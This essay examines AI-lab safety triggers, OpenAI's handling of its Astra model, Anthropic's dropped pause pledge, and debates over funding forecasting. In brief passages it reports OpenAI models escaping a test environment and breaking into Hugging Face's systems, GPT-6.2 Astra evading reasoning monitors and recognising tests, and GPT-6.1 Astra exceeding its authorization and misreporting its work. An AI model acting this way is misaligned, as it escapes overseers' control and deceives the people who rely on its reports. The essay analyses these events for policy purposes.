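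The first warning came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. In further tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI worried that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might reflect answers it had seen in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level.

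| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in training models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Declared Astra Critical and said its safeguards were sufficient for release |
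| September 3 | Released Astra |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that users could ask the model to review code for security flaws but not to create attacks, and that trusted users would be allowed to do more later. OpenAI was stricter with a specialized model in November, which only a small group of vetted customers could use at first, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

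Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when Astra became Critical. If that was September 1, the company had already strengthened the safeguards and could say it met its own standard. If it was August 7, the company should have halted development until it had specified that standard, but some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter controls. The framework requires extra safeguards for models forecast to become Critical, but requires a halt only for models that have reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that the company was still rewriting the framework on August 18, although it had expected to update it before this point. A better trigger would have specified in advance whether "cannot rule out" counts as yes.

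A security breach may have done as much as the framework's threshold to slow OpenAI down. That summer, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI says the two-week pause followed that incident.

OpenAI also controls nearly every part of this trigger. An internal safety group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or someone he chooses makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the other developer.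 OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions, though they are better than an unwritten exception.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations, including METR, that would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This should make the checks more credible, but it does not by itself give anyone outside the company the power to stop a release.

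### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a more complete trigger, which the company uses in monitoring its own research. Automated systems monitor models during training and tool use, and alert the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

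The same alarm can justify different responses in different settings. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse. In ChatGPT, the company may ask the user to review a flagged action before Astra continues. Software developers who connect to the model directly don't get this review step, so their tasks stop. False alarms will disrupt their work more, especially when a task has been running for hours.

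A monitor's error rates can change without any obvious sign. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety report on two later models, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. It also shows more signs of recognizing when it is being tested. If the test in the 1,000-model example caught only 40 percent of dangerous models instead of 80, it would miss 30 of them instead of 10. It would also raise 115 alarms instead of 135, so a regulator who counted alarms might think that models had become safer. People who rely on a monitor should therefore keep testing it with known violations.

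OpenAI also decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, for reasons other than a capability threshold. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorization and on how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. A trigger that measured only dangerous abilities would have missed these shortcomings.

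### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it adopted a new policy without that promise. According to Semafor's report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reported reason was competition, not a test showing that its models were less dangerous than it had thought.

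Anthropic now has to consider its rivals' progress as well as its own model's abilities before it pauses. A reasonable argument for this is that a pause by one company might do little to reduce the risk if less careful companies carried on. OpenAI's exception for unsafe competitors rests on similar reasoning. But the new condition makes a pause least likely when companies are closely matched, which may be when they are most tempted to take risks. A government that had counted on Anthropic's pledge as a safeguard now needs its own response.

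The company can still choose to hold back. According to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, Anthropic said earlier in 2026 that it would not publicly release its Mythos model because it was too good at finding hidden software bugs. It released a version several months later. The delay gave others some time to prepare, but delaying a release is a smaller step than pausing development, and outsiders can't rely on a company to repeat a choice it hasn't promised to make.

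### When a trigger should start a review

Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers, either of which should lead governments and other organizations planning for AGI to revise any plan that assumes AGI is a long way off. One is an AI system that can complete several-week software projects by itself. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

The figure for AI research would be hard to check. Sarma and colleagues think the leading AI companies are best placed to measure it, but the companies may not want to share the result if it could help competitors or invite regulation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies agree on a common way to measure the figure, perhaps with help from governments. Someone would also have to define "substantially", or a company could stay below 50 percent by changing how it counts.

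They warn against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically start a response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to remain difficult for years, but no single achievement dramatically changed policy. They think thresholds are hard to set in advance, people argue about what a threshold means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

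Their examples are weak evidence against triggers, though, because they don't show that anyone had agreed on a response to those achievements. Their other objections are stronger but apply mainly to drastic responses. A government can safely commit to holding a review within 30 days or paying for a second test, because a false alarm would do little harm. It should keep more discretion over whether to suspend an industry's products.

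Sarma and colleagues also explain why decision-makers have made little use of forecasts. An official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening doesn't learn whether she could change that. They recommend asking how the forecast would differ under different policies, and making forecasts part of existing planning. They think senior officials will have to insist on this, since it rarely happens through occasional, informal efforts.

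### Decisions that forecasts have influenced

The clearest historical case is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a computer chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. The US semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its technology plans, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their research and spending. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore's remark that such a prediction becomes more or less self-fulfilling.

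If a forecast of a cyberattack leads a government to improve its defenses and no attack happens, the forecast will look wrong even if the warning helped prevent the attack. To judge whether the warning was useful, evaluators need to know how likely forecasters thought an attack was with and without the improved defenses.

In a more recent case, OpenAI's models improved on cybersecurity tests in 2025, and the company expected the trend to continue. *Strengthening cyber resilience* says the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The forecast gave the company a reason to prepare before a model reached the threshold, but it was an extrapolation from the company's own tests, which takes far fewer resources than a study of outside experts.

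The best public example of research like FRI's informing a decision comes from the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which invited proposals for better tests of AI. Forecasters in the XPT had predicted that AI would soon master most existing tests, and their answers showed that progress on those tests explained little of the disagreement about AI's impact. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, says people told the institute that these results played a part in the decision, and the funder's public announcement cites the XPT. This is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that the funder would have decided differently without the XPT.

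### Does forecasting earn its funding?

In 2026, a post called *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* argued that forecasting had not proved very useful and that effective altruist funders should stop paying for it. Its author had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and had made tens of thousands of dollars on real-money prediction markets, so he stood to gain status if people thought forecasting was valuable. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* thought that Metaculus and INFER, two platforms Open Philanthropy had funded, had little publicly visible impact for their cost, and doubted that private influence made up for it.

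In his reply, *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, Rosenberg acknowledges a personal interest in the answer. He says FRI has influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but he can't publish most of the details. He thinks a fair comparison is with think tanks and organizations that publish data, whose influence is also hard to trace. Governments and philanthropists are spending billions of dollars on AI policy, so he considers it reasonable to spend a small fraction of that on better estimates.

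He also concedes that forecasting has had far less impact than he hoped, that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and that researchers still struggle to fit policy-conditional forecasts to decision-makers' needs.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The critic's experience is with prediction markets, while Rosenberg mainly defends studies that pay experts to answer questions about policies. Rosenberg agrees that prediction markets are bad at measuring the effects of policies and give people little incentive to forecast distant or unlikely events. The decision on AI tests supports his case for expert studies, but it is one decision, and most of the account comes from the organization that benefits. His confidential examples may be enough to persuade funders who can examine them, but they shouldn't persuade anyone else.

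Whether a forecasting study is worth its cost depends on how much money it could influence, how likely it is to change where that money goes, and how much better the new allocation would be. Suppose a $2 million study could inform $100 million of grants. If it has a 10 percent chance of changing the grants, and a change would make them 20 percent more valuable, the study is worth 0.10 × 0.20 × $100 million, or $2 million, which just covers its cost. With a 2 percent chance of changing the grants, it would be worth only $400,000. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. If the same study cost $20,000, it would need only a 0.1 percent chance of changing the grants to break even.

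Funders could measure that chance by writing down, before paying for a study, what they plan to do without it and which results would change the plan. If the decision is confidential, they could publish the record later. If 30 studies like the $2 million one changed no decisions, the critic would have a strong case, because that would happen only about 4 percent of the time if each study had a 10 percent chance of changing a decision.
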